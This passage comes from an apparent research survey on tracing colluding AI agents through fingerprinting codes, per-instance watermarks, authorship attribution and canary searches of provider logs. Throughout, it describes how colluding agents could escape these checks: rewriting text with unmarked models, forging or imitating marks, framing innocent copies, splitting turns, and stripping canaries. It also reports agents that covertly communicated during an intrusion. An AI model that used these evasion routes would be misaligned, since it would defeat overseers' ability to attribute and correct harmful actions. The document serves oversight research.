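but the constant in front is very large. They mention another code that appears much shorter, but could not work out its details to their satisfaction. If a code twice as long were enough, which seems optimistic, the overseer would need about 2,600 blocks. That is still about a tenth of the number needed to fill every position of the shorter code.

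All of this depends on the colluders not knowing which position each block belongs to. Otherwise, they could publish only blocks from a single position, and the overseer would recover only one bit. Without undetectability, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a trace only if the colluders publish nearly all the marked text they received. Many well-known watermarks lack this property, including those that make the model favour words from a secret list.

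### More text than a session contains

How much text this amounts to depends on how predictable the text is. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that typical language models produce about one bit of surprise per word. At that rate, counting each word as one token, a block would be about 6,500 words long under the rule above with λ = 7. Li and colleagues measured 3.4 to 5.5 bits per token in three small models, which would shorten a block to 220 to 570 tokens.

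| Blocks needed | If a block is 220 tokens | If a block is 6,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24,600 (every position filled) | 5.4 million tokens | 160 million tokens |
| 2,600 (half filled, code twice as long) | 570,000 tokens | 17 million tokens |

An agent that takes 100 steps in a session and writes 200 words at each produces 20,000 words, or about 90 of the shorter blocks or three of the longer ones. Even if five colluders each published everything they wrote in a session, the overseer would have at most about 450 blocks, far fewer than 2,600. A leaked memo might not contain one full block.

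These lengths come from a proof and may be far longer than a practical system would need. But with this watermark, the scheme still looks unusable for tracing one leak to one of a few colluding agents.

### Shorter marks since 2025

Researchers have since greatly reduced the amount of text needed to identify a user who acts alone. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) hides a 32-bit message, enough to give each of four billion users a different number, in 200 tokens of text. It recovered the whole message from 89.8% of texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method, BiMark. After an attack replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, WeaveMark recovered 86.0% of 16-bit messages, compared with 30.7% for BiMark.

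Much of the improvement comes from spreading each bit over more of the text. BiMark uses each token for a single bit, so in a short text some bits get plenty of evidence and others almost none. WeaveMark lets every token contribute to several bits. It also adds redundant bits and, when correcting errors, gives more weight to the bits with clearer evidence.

At 32 bits per 200 tokens, a 1,704-bit codeword would fit into about 11,000 tokens, fewer than in the imaginary session above. But Park and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion, and their method could have trouble with spliced text because its error correction assumes that all the evidence comes from one message. Given a mixture of several, it might output a message that none of the colluders had, an error that fingerprinting codes are designed to prevent.

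Other recent papers address different obstacles. *ArcMark* (2026) derives the most bits each token can carry without distorting the model's choice of words. *QuantileMark* (2026) aims to make evidence accumulate equally fast for every user ID, so that no user is easier to identify than another. *SAEMark* (2025) selects among a model's finished outputs, so an overseer could use it on a model that another company hosts. The paper lists resistance to collusion as a goal, but doesn't claim that forgery is impossible for someone who knows the keys.

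Providers have started to watermark their models' text, but rewording can still weaken the signal. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) compared watermarks and found that rewording removes about half the signal of the best one. No practical text watermark seems to have a proven limit on false accusations when users collude yet.

### Rewriting, other models and borrowed accounts

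A determined attacker may be able to remove any watermark. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that under certain assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can erase any watermark while keeping the text's quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) also concludes from earlier work that robust watermarking can't last indefinitely.

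This doesn't contradict the tracing theorem, which applies only if enough blocks survive. Cohen and colleagues reply that a watermark is still useful if it makes a bad actor's job harder. That is reasonable for a human scammer but less so for an agent, which can rewrite a page in seconds.

An agent normally writes with the model it runs on, so if that model is watermarked, any text the agent rewrites carries a watermark too. When copy 9 rewrites copy 7's memo, it removes copy 7's watermark and adds its own. The overseer can then trace the memo to copy 9, but not to copy 7, which may have supplied the secret.

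The reply fails if copy 9 can use an unmarked model. It could send the memo to another company's model, or run one whose weights are public, and the rewritten memo would contain no mark. The agents in the July intrusion had reached the internet, so they could have done this. An overseer would then have to rely on network logs to find out which agent sent the memo out for rewriting.

A user may also hold several accounts. Each account counts as a separate colluder, just as each marked version of a document does, so the overseer has to plan for the number of accounts rather than the number of people.

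Borrowed and stolen accounts are worse, because tracing then leads to the account's owner. If the colluders used someone's outputs, the theorem counts that person as a colluder, even if they didn't take part willingly.

### One key for each instance

An overseer who runs all the agents can avoid much of this. As with marked documents, the software that serves the model can choose the mark by session instead of by login, so an agent that steals a colleague's password would still write with its own mark. To use copy 4's mark, it would have to reuse text that copy 4 had written or ask copy 4 to write for it.

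The overseer also has far fewer than 180 million users, so giving each one a separate key, an option that Cohen and colleagues rejected, looks attractive. With 1,000 instances, this takes 1,000 keys, fewer than the 3,408 that the L-bit scheme needs for 1,704 positions. A single surviving block then identifies the instance that wrote it. If five colluders splice their outputs and a block from each survives, the overseer can name all five. This approach needs no fingerprinting code and works for any number of colluders.

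Trying every key is slow, but Cohen and colleagues' tracing procedure also checks users one at a time. This is too slow for a spam filter that has to check every message, but an investigator with one leaked document can wait. If short-lived instances have used a million keys over a year, the investigator can start with the keys of instances that were running in the right week.

More keys also create more chances of a false match, so the overseer needs stronger evidence from each passage, but this takes only modestly more text. Li and colleagues tested separate keys on text from GPT-2, a small older model, using a watermark that favours words from a secret list. To name the right user half the time, they needed 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million.

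These tests used unedited text from one writer at a time, and an accusation would require much better than even odds. The watermark was also not undetectable, and agents read a great deal of one another's writing, so a colluder might learn to imitate the mark and frame another agent. An undetectable mark should prevent this, but it needs the longer blocks. According to Li and colleagues, accurately attributing edited text without altering the model's word choices is an open problem.

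### Actions that leave nothing to mark

Many harmful actions involve hardly any writing. An agent that deletes a folder, grants itself administrator rights or runs a standard command produces only a few predictable tokens. A password must be passed on exactly, which leaves no choice of words in which to hide a watermark. An agent can also do harm by staying silent about what it has seen.

In the July intrusion, watermarks would have been more useful for the agents' messages than for the break-in. Each agent on the message board left nearly 60 messages and files on average. An overseer without transcripts but with a separate watermark key for each instance could have tested all the messages under one name together. This might also have exposed agents posting under each other's names. But much of the text was commands, code and file paths, which leave less room for a watermark than ordinary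 prose.

For leaked documents, a watermark works best on text that an agent has rewritten at length, which is where fingerprinting is weakest. An agent that copies the accounts word for word adds no watermark, but it preserves the fingerprint already in its version. A forum post that contains only the revenue figure is too short for either method.

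## Recovering each agent's part from the final text alone

If each instance writes with its own watermark key, an overseer may also be able to tell which agent wrote each part of a shared text. Suppose copies 2, 9 and 12 write a report for investors, and the overseer wants to know which of them wrote a paragraph that makes a false claim about a supplier. The company has deleted its logs, and the report went out by email without the agents' names.

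*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Implicit Execution Tracing for recovering each agent's part from the final text. Each agent has a key that slightly changes its choice of words, and an auditor with all the keys can later estimate where one agent's writing stops and another's begins.

### Scoring the text for each agent

The mark comes from *Waterfall* (Lau, Niu and colleagues, 2024). Before the model chooses each token, the software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. It then raises the probability of tokens in some parts of that order and lowers it in others, following a smooth wave. The order changes at every step, so the mark doesn't favour the same words throughout.

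For each agent, the auditor repeats the shuffle with that agent's key and scores the token by the height of the wave where it lands. After "revenue", for example, copy 2's key might put "rose" near a crest, for a score of 0.9, while copy 9's key puts it in a trough, for a score of −0.6. One token is weak evidence, since copy 9 could also have written "rose". Over many tokens, the right key's scores average above zero, while a wrong key's average about zero.

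Write xⱼ(a) for the score of token j under agent a's key. The auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens starting at token t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of xⱼ(a) from j = t to j = t + w − 1

In the main experiments, the window was 64 tokens wide and moved 16 tokens at a time. Suppose copy 2 wrote the first 80 tokens of a text and copy 9 wrote the next 96. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the right key average 0.4 and the wrong key 0.

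| Window starts at token | 1 | 17 | 33 | 49 | 65 | 81 | 97 | 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 2's score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy 9's score | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leader's margin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Running total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. It shrinks near the change of author because the windows there contain both copies' writing. The program subtracts the average margin, 0.3, from each margin and keeps a running total of the results. It puts a boundary where the total is furthest from zero, if that distance exceeds a threshold, and then searches the rest of the text in the same way. Finally, it labels each segment with the agent that dominates it.

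Here the boundary falls at token 65, so the program credits copy 9 with 16 tokens that copy 2 wrote. It labels 160 of the 176 tokens correctly, or 91%. Nian and colleagues also measure each agent's overlap, which is the number of tokens the agent wrote and was credited with, divided by all the tokens it wrote, was credited with, or both. The overlap is 64/80 for copy 2 and 96/112 for copy 9, an average of 0.83.

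### Groups of four to six agents

The main experiments used conversations among four, five or six agents running on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agents were connected in a chain, in a star around one central agent, or in a branching tree, with 484 conversations for each combination. The table shows the percentage of tokens that each method credited to the right agent, as a range across the three arrangements.

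| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5 mini to divide the text | 31–32 | 25–26 | 19–21 |
| Sequence labeller, without marks | 75–76 | 74–76 | 73–77 |
| Best of two other watermarks | 83–84 | 79–80 | 79–81 |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 86–87 | 83–85 | 82–83 |

The language model did little better than guessing. The sequence labeller compares each passage with a prototype of each agent's writing and assumes that the agent who wrote one passage usually wrote the next. It did surprisingly well for agents that share a model, perhaps because they had different roles in the conversations. If two copies had the same role, the labeller would have much less evidence to tell them apart, but their marks would still differ.

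Implicit Execution Tracing scored between 0.81 and 0.84 on overlap, and no other method scored above 0.73. The arrangement of the agents made little difference. The method also recovered the order of the agents in the text, but that order doesn't show who sent messages to whom.

Nian and colleagues then tested whether the marks could help find the cause of a failure, using logs from the Who&When dataset. They replaced every agent's name with "Agent" and asked a language model which agent had made the decisive error. When the model read the whole log at once, its accuracy fell from 54% to 4%. Using the marks to restore the names raised it to 24%. The 4% is a weak baseline, because a model that sees only "Agent" has no names to choose from, and 24% is less than half the accuracy with the original names.

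In another test, they left the names in place but joined all the messages together and cut the text at random points. The marks raised accuracy from 25% to 37% when the model read the whole log, but by only about 3.5 percentage points with each of two other questioning methods. The tests mainly used 126 logs, so a gain of 3.5 points means four or five more correct answers.

The marks had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in tests with 100 arithmetic problems and 100 school mathematics problems, whether one agent answered alone or several debated. With so few problems, the tests could have missed a drop of several percentage points, and accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of writing quality. A stronger mark makes attribution more accurate, but Nian and colleagues chose a fairly weak one to protect the agents' performance.

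### How short a passage can be

The paper gives no minimum length for a passage, but the window width sets a rough one. If copy 12 adds a sentence in the middle of copy 2's text, copy 12 can outscore copy 2 only in a window where it wrote more than half the tokens. With 64-token windows, the sentence must be longer than 32 tokens, or about twenty words. The program would probably credit a shorter sentence to copy 2.

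Narrower windows can pick out shorter passages, but each contains less evidence. With four agents in a chain, accuracy was about 81% with 16-token windows and 86% with 64-token windows. With 256-token windows, it fell to 77% in one run and 64% in another, because many windows contained several agents' writing.

A longer list of suspects also requires more text. The length grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from four to 1,000 would take roughly five times as much. Li and colleagues find that a subtler mark also requires longer passages. They prove that, with marks of this kind, some passages are long enough to show that a machine wrote them but too short for any method to show which user was responsible. Nian and colleagues did little testing of longer lists. When they added eight unused keys to a group of four, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

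Colluders could exploit the minimum length by taking short turns. If copies 7 and 9 alternate every 20 tokens, each writes about half of every window, and which one scores higher varies at random. The auditor could instead score the whole document under each key, which would show that both contributed but not who wrote which sentence. If c colluders contribute equally, each one's average score falls to 1/c of its usual value, so the auditor needs about c² times as much text, the same growth as with fingerprinting codes.

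### Missing and forged marks

Nian and colleagues assume that agents are "honest-but-instrumented", meaning that they mark their text as instructed. The paper doesn't cover agents that deliberately suppress or forge marks, so its accuracy figures don't apply to colluders.

A colluder's simplest way to avoid detection is to write without a mark. The program always attributes a passage to some agent, so it attributes an unmarked one to whichever agent's key happens to score highest. If three of the company's twenty copies are colluding and one of them writes the false paragraph without a mark, the program will attribute it to an innocent copy about 85% of the time.

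The auditor can prevent most of these errors by naming an agent only when its score is too high to be a coincidence. Li and colleagues analyse such a rule for watermarks that leave the model's overall choice of words unchanged. With 1,000 agents and a one-in-1,000 chance of accusing any innocent agent, a passage must contain about 20 bits of surprise, or about twenty words at one bit per word. This calculation applies only to unedited text.

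If each agent holds its own key, colluders can also lend or steal keys, as they can with passwords. The experiments used consecutive numbers starting at 42 as the agents' keys, which is fine for a test, but a real system would need keys that nobody could guess.

An agent might also learn to imitate a mark without the key. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns marks in agents' actions, warns that an attacker with enough records could learn which choices a watermark favours in each situation. An attacker could probably learn which words a watermark favours in the same way. In the main experiments, each shuffle depended only on the key and the preceding token, so a colluder that had read enough of copy 4's writing could learn which words copy 4 tends to use after "revenue".

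Framing another agent can be even easier if a colluder edits its text. Suppose copy 4 writes, "The supplier did not miss its payments", and a colluder deletes "not". Nearly all of copy 4's watermark survives, but the colluder made the false claim. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) describes this problem, in which a watermark can still identify its owner after an edit changes the text's meaning.

Digital signatures offer more protection against forgery, but they are fragile. In one signature-based scheme from *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), the signed block of text can't tolerate any changes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proposes a compromise that tolerates limited editing and lets the verifier reconstruct the original output. An overseer could then see that copy 4's sentence had originally contained "not".

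### Copying and rewriting

If copy 9 pastes copy 2's paragraph into the report, the paragraph keeps copy 2's mark. The auditor will correctly conclude that copy 2 wrote it, but won't learn that copy 9 added it to the report.

If copy 9 rewrites copy 2's paragraph, copy 2's mark weakens. Nian and colleagues translated text into another language and back, which lowered accuracy by 2.4% for French and 5.3% for Chinese, relative to the original score. But they told the program where each segment began and ended, and they weren't trying to remove the marks. They acknowledge that the marks weaken further as the rewriting gets heavier.

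Lau and colleagues tested rewriting more thoroughly, though apparently with a much stronger mark. Before any changes, their detector ranked a random marked text above a random unmarked one 99% of the time. This fell to 88% after a language model paraphrased the text and to 82% after the text was marked again with a second key. So a paragraph that copy 9 has rewritten may contain traces of the original copy's mark as well as its own, and an auditor could look for a second author as well as the leading one.

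Finding a second mark doesn't prove that its owner colluded. When Lau and colleagues had a model answer questions about a marked article, the answers repeated enough phrases for the detector to rank them correctly 78% of the time. Copy 9 could pick up traces of copy 2's mark by honestly summarising copy 2's work. A team's final report is especially likely to contain such mixtures if one agent edits everyone's drafts. The main experiments avoided this difficulty by using conversations in which each agent's messages were left unedited.

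### Who worded it and who decided it

Suppose copy 2 tells copy 9, "Say that the supplier missed three payments", and copy 9 writes the paragraph without knowing that the claim is false. Copy 2 decided what to claim, but someone who read the marks perfectly would still attribute the claim to copy 9, which worded it.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do not consider recovering authors from text a substitute for good logs. In tests they cite, software that checked each tool call and recorded it with a tamper-evident signature added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, but the records identified the immediate actor more reliably than whoever had delegated the task. Credentials have the same problem when one agent acts at another's request.

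With a complete history, an overseer can look for the origin of a claim. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) traces an agent's action back to the earlier messages and other sources that bear on it. The paper cautions that this chain of evidence doesn't assign responsibility to individuals. The method also requires the history, which the company with the investors' report has deleted.

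Some newer watermarks mark an agent's decisions instead of its words. *TRACE* (2026) explains that most of a text watermark disappears when software turns an agent's output into a logged action, such as opening a file. It describes earlier schemes that use a key to influence which action an agent chooses. These schemes work only if a log of the actions survives, and the key can have little influence when only one tool makes sense.

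A similar mark might survive in a report if a key influenced the choice of facts. Suppose copy 2 could support its claim with any of several equally good examples, and its key determined which ones it suggested. Copy 9 could then reword the examples without removing copy 2's mark. But the three missed payments alone would be far too little evidence to identify anyone.

### If the provider applies the keys

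An agent that uses a hosted model normally can't apply this kind of mark itself, because that requires changing the model's probabilities as it generates text. The provider can apply the mark and assign a key to each session without showing it to the agent. A colluder then has no key to lend or steal, and can't switch the mark off. The provider could also delete old conversations for privacy and keep only the keys and a list of the sessions that used them.

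As with other watermarks, colluders could still evade this one by using an unmarked model or asking copy 4 to write for them. They could also copy each other's text. If copy 9 reproduces copy 2's paragraph word for word, the text is too predictable to take on copy 9's mark, and copy 2's mark remains. If the agents use models from several providers, the auditor needs each provider's keys or has to ask each provider to test the text.

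Keys held by the provider would identify copy 9 as the writer of the false paragraph more reliably than keys held by the agents. But if copy 9 was following copy 2's instructions, the overseer would still need to find those instructions.

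## Planting signals that a model provider can find in its logs

The victim of a harmful agent usually has neither the agent's watermark keys nor its logs. Suppose an agent phones pensioners, pretends to be their bank and asks them to move their savings. The victims know what the agent said and which number it called from, but not which model it runs on or who pays for it. The model's provider knows which account pays for each session and logs what the model reads and writes, but it can't tell which of its sessions is making these calls.

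In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Ruben Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. An investigator plants canaries, distinctive signals that a provider can search for, in something the agent will read. The provider then searches its logs for the session that read them.

Investigators can already trace an agent through phone records, payments and court orders, but Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way. Even in the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection only when they compared their evidence.

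### From the phone call to the account

The search has four steps.

1. The investigator lists n possible canaries that suit the situation, picks k of them at random and keeps the choice secret.
2. The investigator puts the k canaries into something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. The investigator sends the k canaries and a narrow time window to every provider that might host the model.
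4. Each provider checks what its sessions read during that window, and lists those that contain at least m of the k canaries, with the best matches first.

The investigator needs authority to make such a request, as the police or a phone company's fraud team might have. The provider records each request and doesn't tell the agent's operator about it. A narrow time window keeps the search manageable, because the provider has to check only the sessions running then.

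Planting canaries is easy if the agent is already talking to someone. If it is on a call with a pensioner, for example, the investigator could take over the pensioner's side. Planting them is harder if the agent chooses where to go, because the investigator has to predict its next stop, such as the next server on a network, and leave the canaries there with an alarm that records when the agent reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the alarm never goes off and the provider has nothing to search for in its logs.

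Companies already use similar decoys to catch intruders. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), a post by Thinkst, which sells such decoys, argues that AI agents pursue their objectives so persistently that decoys may work even better on them than on people.

### Exact strings and canaries of meaning

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a message to customer support. If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, the provider can find the string with an ordinary text search. In tests, this search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's response.

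The string still has to reach the model intact. Speech recognition may mishear a code, and an agent may summarise a page before the model reads it. When a language model extracted the content of web pages first, each of the eight most durable kinds of visible string survived more than 60% of the time.

The investigator doesn't always need to plant a signal, because a long passage that the agent read can serve as one if no other session contains it. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a similar US case from 2025, in which the administrator of several child abuse websites told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT and the replies he had received. Investigators obtained a warrant for the account with those prompts and replies, and OpenAI apparently supplied the account's data. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely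 because the replies were long and specific.

An operator who wants to hide can reword incoming text before it reaches the model, which destroys exact strings. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues put the signal in the meaning or form of the content. The signal might be the caller's mood and choice of topic in a phone call, or the layout and purpose of a web page. The provider detects these properties with a classifier run on either the session's text or the model's internal activations.

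Many callers are angry, so anger alone doesn't identify anyone. The investigator instead uses a combination of properties from a long list, all about equally common in ordinary content. The properties should also matter to the agent's task, so that its operator can't remove them without making the agent perform worse. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is frightened or suspicious will probably be worse at persuading them.

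Keeping the choice of signals secret makes it harder for an operator to remove them. Suppose the list has 30 properties, the investigator plants five, and the provider requires three. An operator who suppresses 15 of the 30 without knowing which five were planted will escape half the time. To be sure of escaping, the operator would have to suppress 28.

### Conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

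Chocron and colleagues tested canaries of meaning in three settings. The first used synthetic twelve-message conversations and a list of 30 writing habits. In the second, they took properties from a list of 28, which included "charity", "online casino" and "photo gallery", and added them to real web pages. In the third, a small model tried to solve web hacking exercises whose pages carried properties from the same list.

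The table shows results with five canaries. In the targeted rewriting row, the operator knew the full list but not which five the investigator had chosen.

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries required for a match | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after targeted rewriting | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
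| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting had little effect on web pages, which repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text. It worked far better on conversations, where each canary appeared in only one message. This weakness is serious because scam agents work through conversations.

Requiring more canaries for a match reduces false matches but makes the provider miss more marked text. On web pages, requiring all five canaries cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the share of marked pages found fell to 86.3%. Planting more canaries can reduce both kinds of error. With nine in a conversation and four required, the provider found 99.4% of marked conversations.

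The hacking results come from a small sample. With five canaries there were 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means 27 of them. The false-match rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions, so one false match adds about 0.7 percentage points. Chocron and colleagues also chose the detector's sensitivity for this setting after seeing how different levels performed.

They warn that the marked examples in the web and hacking tests were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have succeeded partly because it had more text to read. In their results for marked hacking sessions, the detector reported an average of about 25 of the 28 properties, although nobody had planted more than seven. It reported about six on unmarked sessions. A search for the wrong five canaries would therefore probably have matched most marked sessions too. The detector may be recognising padded pages rather than the particular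 properties the investigator chose.

The conversation results look sounder on this point, because only 1.9% of conversations met the threshold when the provider searched for nine canaries other than the ones planted and required five matches.

### What evasion costs

Rewriting can damage the information an agent needs. In a conversation test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. The provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. In the hacking exercises, rewriting lowered the share the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six canaries, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

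These losses did not appear in the tests shown in the table, which used five canaries. Agents behind the rewriting software solved 25% of the exercises in those tests, compared with 21% without it. The difference is probably chance, since each figure comes from 28 sessions. Success rates also ranged from 21% to 50% when canaries were planted without any rewriting, compared with 46% on unmarked pages. The tests suggest that evasion causes agents to solve fewer exercises, but they don't measure the effect well.

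An operator could instead refuse any content that contains too many properties from the list. But ordinary content contains them too, so the operator would also refuse a lot of harmless traffic. Chocron and colleagues measured this with more canaries and stricter requirements.

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries required for a match | 6 of 7 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 7 |
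| Marked sessions found if nobody evades | 76.7% | 79.0% | 96.9% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 0.23% | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary traffic an evader discards | 45.9% | 84.0% | 42.7% |

Whether that is enough to deter an operator depends on its business. A company whose support agent ignored 84% of its customers would soon lose those customers, but a scammer whose calls cost almost nothing might accept losing the same share of them.

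### Sixty-seven innocent sessions

As with any test for a rare offender, false matches can easily outnumber true ones. Suppose each of five canaries occurs in 20% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an ordinary session contains at least four of them is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0064 + 0.00032 = 0.67%

If 10,000 sessions are running in the time window and one is guilty, about 67 innocent sessions will match too, so only about one match in 70 will be the guilty session.

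Real properties aren't independent. For example, a page that looks like a shop is also likely to look like a catalogue. At the rates measured with five canaries, 10,000 unmarked sessions would produce about 150 false matches in conversations, 360 in hacking exercises and 1,060 on web pages.

For this reason the provider returns a ranked list of candidates instead of a verdict. The list is still useful, because checking 68 sessions is much easier than checking 10,000. The provider's log also contains what the model wrote, so staff can search it for the words the pensioner heard. A match is much stronger evidence than the canaries, which only narrow the search.

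The investigator can also plant a second, different set of canaries later in the call. If an ordinary session's chance of matching were again 0.67%, fewer than one ordinary session in 10,000 would match both sets. In practice the number would be higher, because a long session that covers many subjects is more likely to match any set.

Planting an exact string avoids most of this arithmetic. An unrelated session is unlikely to contain "RMA-7T4Q19", so a single match nearly proves that the session received the investigator's message, directly or through someone else.

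### When the reader is not the culprit

The search identifies a session that read the planted signal, but in a group of agents, a different session may have done the harm. Each test involved a single agent, so the results don't show how well the method works on a group.

Suppose the telephone scam uses two agents. One talks to the pensioners and sends summaries to the other, which decides what to say next. All five canaries reach the first agent, but perhaps only three appear in the summary. If the provider requires four, the search finds only the agent that was relaying messages. An exact string might appear in both sessions, and the provider could then tell from the log times which agent read it first, but not which one was in charge. To find that out, someone has to read the log of the first session and follow its messages to the second.

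If the second agent runs on another company's model, no single provider can see the whole exchange. The investigator would have to send the same canaries to both providers and combine their results. A group that divided its reading among many sessions might leave too few canaries in any one session to produce a match.

The account behind a session may also not be enough to identify the agent. If all twenty copies in the company with the leaked revenue figure share one account, the provider can identify the company and perhaps the session, but only the company's own records can show which copy the session belonged to.

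If an account is stolen, canaries lead the provider to its owner instead of the thief, as watermarks do. The provider can still suspend the account to stop its calls. Login records might show that someone else was using the account, but canaries can't, because the thief's session reads them just as the owner's would.

Colluders can also use the search to frame an innocent agent. If one of them forwards the investigator's message to that agent, all the canaries arrive intact, and the innocent agent's session ranks as high as the guilty agent's. The colluder can do this without knowing which parts of the message are canaries. The provider can detect the framing by checking what each session did, since an agent that received the message but never phoned anyone is unlikely to be the scammer.

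### Mapping who passes information to whom

An overseer who runs all the agents could use canaries to trace how information moves between them. Suppose each of the twenty copies receives its own random string in its version of the quarterly accounts. If copy 4's string appears in what copy 9 reads at 10:05, information has passed from copy 4 to copy 9. The overseer can search every session for every string and draw a map with an arrow for each transfer.

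Such a map would be most revealing where agents aren't supposed to communicate. OpenAI had meant the agents in the July intrusion to work alone, so a string from one agent's task files in another's session would have exposed a hidden channel, even if nobody knew where it was. Arrows are much weaker evidence in an ordinary team, where agents routinely share documents.

Some arrows would also be ambiguous. If copy 4's string appears in copy 9's session at 10:05 and in copy 12's at 10:20, copy 12 may have received it from either copy 4 or copy 9. The overseer could resolve this by having software add a new string whenever an agent sends a message. Text that reached copy 12 through copy 9 would then carry strings from both copy 4 and copy 9.

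Colluders who compared their versions would notice the strings and could delete them, just as they can change the marks of a fingerprinting code. Canaries based on meaning are harder to remove, but they would add false arrows to the map. With twenty copies, testing each copy's canaries against the other nineteen sessions takes 380 checks. If the wrong canaries matched 1.9% of the time, as in the conversation test, the map would have about seven false arrows. With a detector like the one in the hacking exercises, which reported almost every property on marked pages, the map would probably be useless. Nobody seems to have tried either kind of canary on a group of agents.

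### Private models and the provider's word

The protocol can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on private machines, because no provider has a log of it. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents, arguing that even sophisticated criminals rely on hosted models. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government bodies. Open models count as hosted if the operator rents access from a company that runs them.

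Thinkst, however, calls it almost certain that real attacks will use models without guard rails. A log search could still find some of these attacks, since some of those models may run on a hosting company's servers. But an attacker could also run a capable model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July intrusion. If only some members of a group used hosted models, a search would reveal only part of the group.

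Even with a hosted model, the investigator has to trust the provider to search honestly and to record correctly which account each session belongs to. A provider that colludes with the operator could report that it found nothing. A provider might also be reluctant to find a match if its own agents were responsible, as OpenAI's were in July. An investigator could test a provider by planting canaries for an agent on the investigator's own account and checking whether the search finds that account. A successful test would show that the search works, but not that the provider will report an embarrassing result.

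The provider must also have kept the records. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) agrees to preserve data for 90 days after a valid request, and for another 90 if asked again. Without a request, it might not keep the records.

### The privacy objection

The provider has to search every user's sessions to find one. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in geofence warrants, which police use to get a company's data on every phone that was in a certain area at a certain time. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that police carry out a search when they obtain such location data. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable.

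*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that US law already requires a warrant for prompts and replies, and urges AI companies to refuse broad requests for everyone who entered a particular prompt. Geofence warrants, which seek data on every device in an area during a set period, grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. If AI providers made a similar change to how they store logs, they could no longer search them for canaries.

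Existing policies fit the protocol badly. OpenAI requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but a canary search is meant to find an account that nobody can identify yet. OpenAI also notifies users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, whereas the protocol depends on the operator not finding out. The 2025 warrant suggests that OpenAI can be flexible when a request points to exactly one account, but that flexibility may not extend to a search that returns 68 candidates.

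Chocron and colleagues reply that the search happens entirely inside the provider, so the investigator never sees unrelated sessions. Ordinary users don't have to register their agents or reveal who they are. The researchers would also limit requests to authorised parties, keep records for audit, and have the provider review each match before anyone acts on it.

This addresses the worry that investigators would read strangers' conversations, but it gives less protection to the innocent people on the list. If the provider passed on all 68 accounts, 67 people would come under suspicion because of the mood of a conversation or the layout of a page. The provider should therefore compare each session with what the victim reported and disclose only the sessions that match.

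The reply also allows a more deliberate abuse. Canaries reveal who read something, even if the reader did no harm, so an official could plant them on a website for protesters and ask a provider whose agents had visited it. Pfefferkorn raises a similar concern about warrants for prompts on protest or abortion. Requiring the investigator to first show evidence of harm by the agent being traced would block that use, but still allow a search for the agent that telephones pensioners.

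## Detecting secret coordination and naming its members

A canary search starts after somebody has noticed harm. But agents can also collude before anything leaks, while every message they send looks like ordinary work. For example, two of the company's twenty copies might be steering the choice of a supplier, and the overseer may only suspect it.

The overseer then wants to know whether anyone in the group is colluding and, if so, who. A monitor can be right that a group is colluding and still name the wrong members, though papers often merge the two questions. Naming the members is also much harder, because whether twenty copies are colluding has only two possible answers, while there are about a million possible groups of two or more among them.

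### Four agents on a committee

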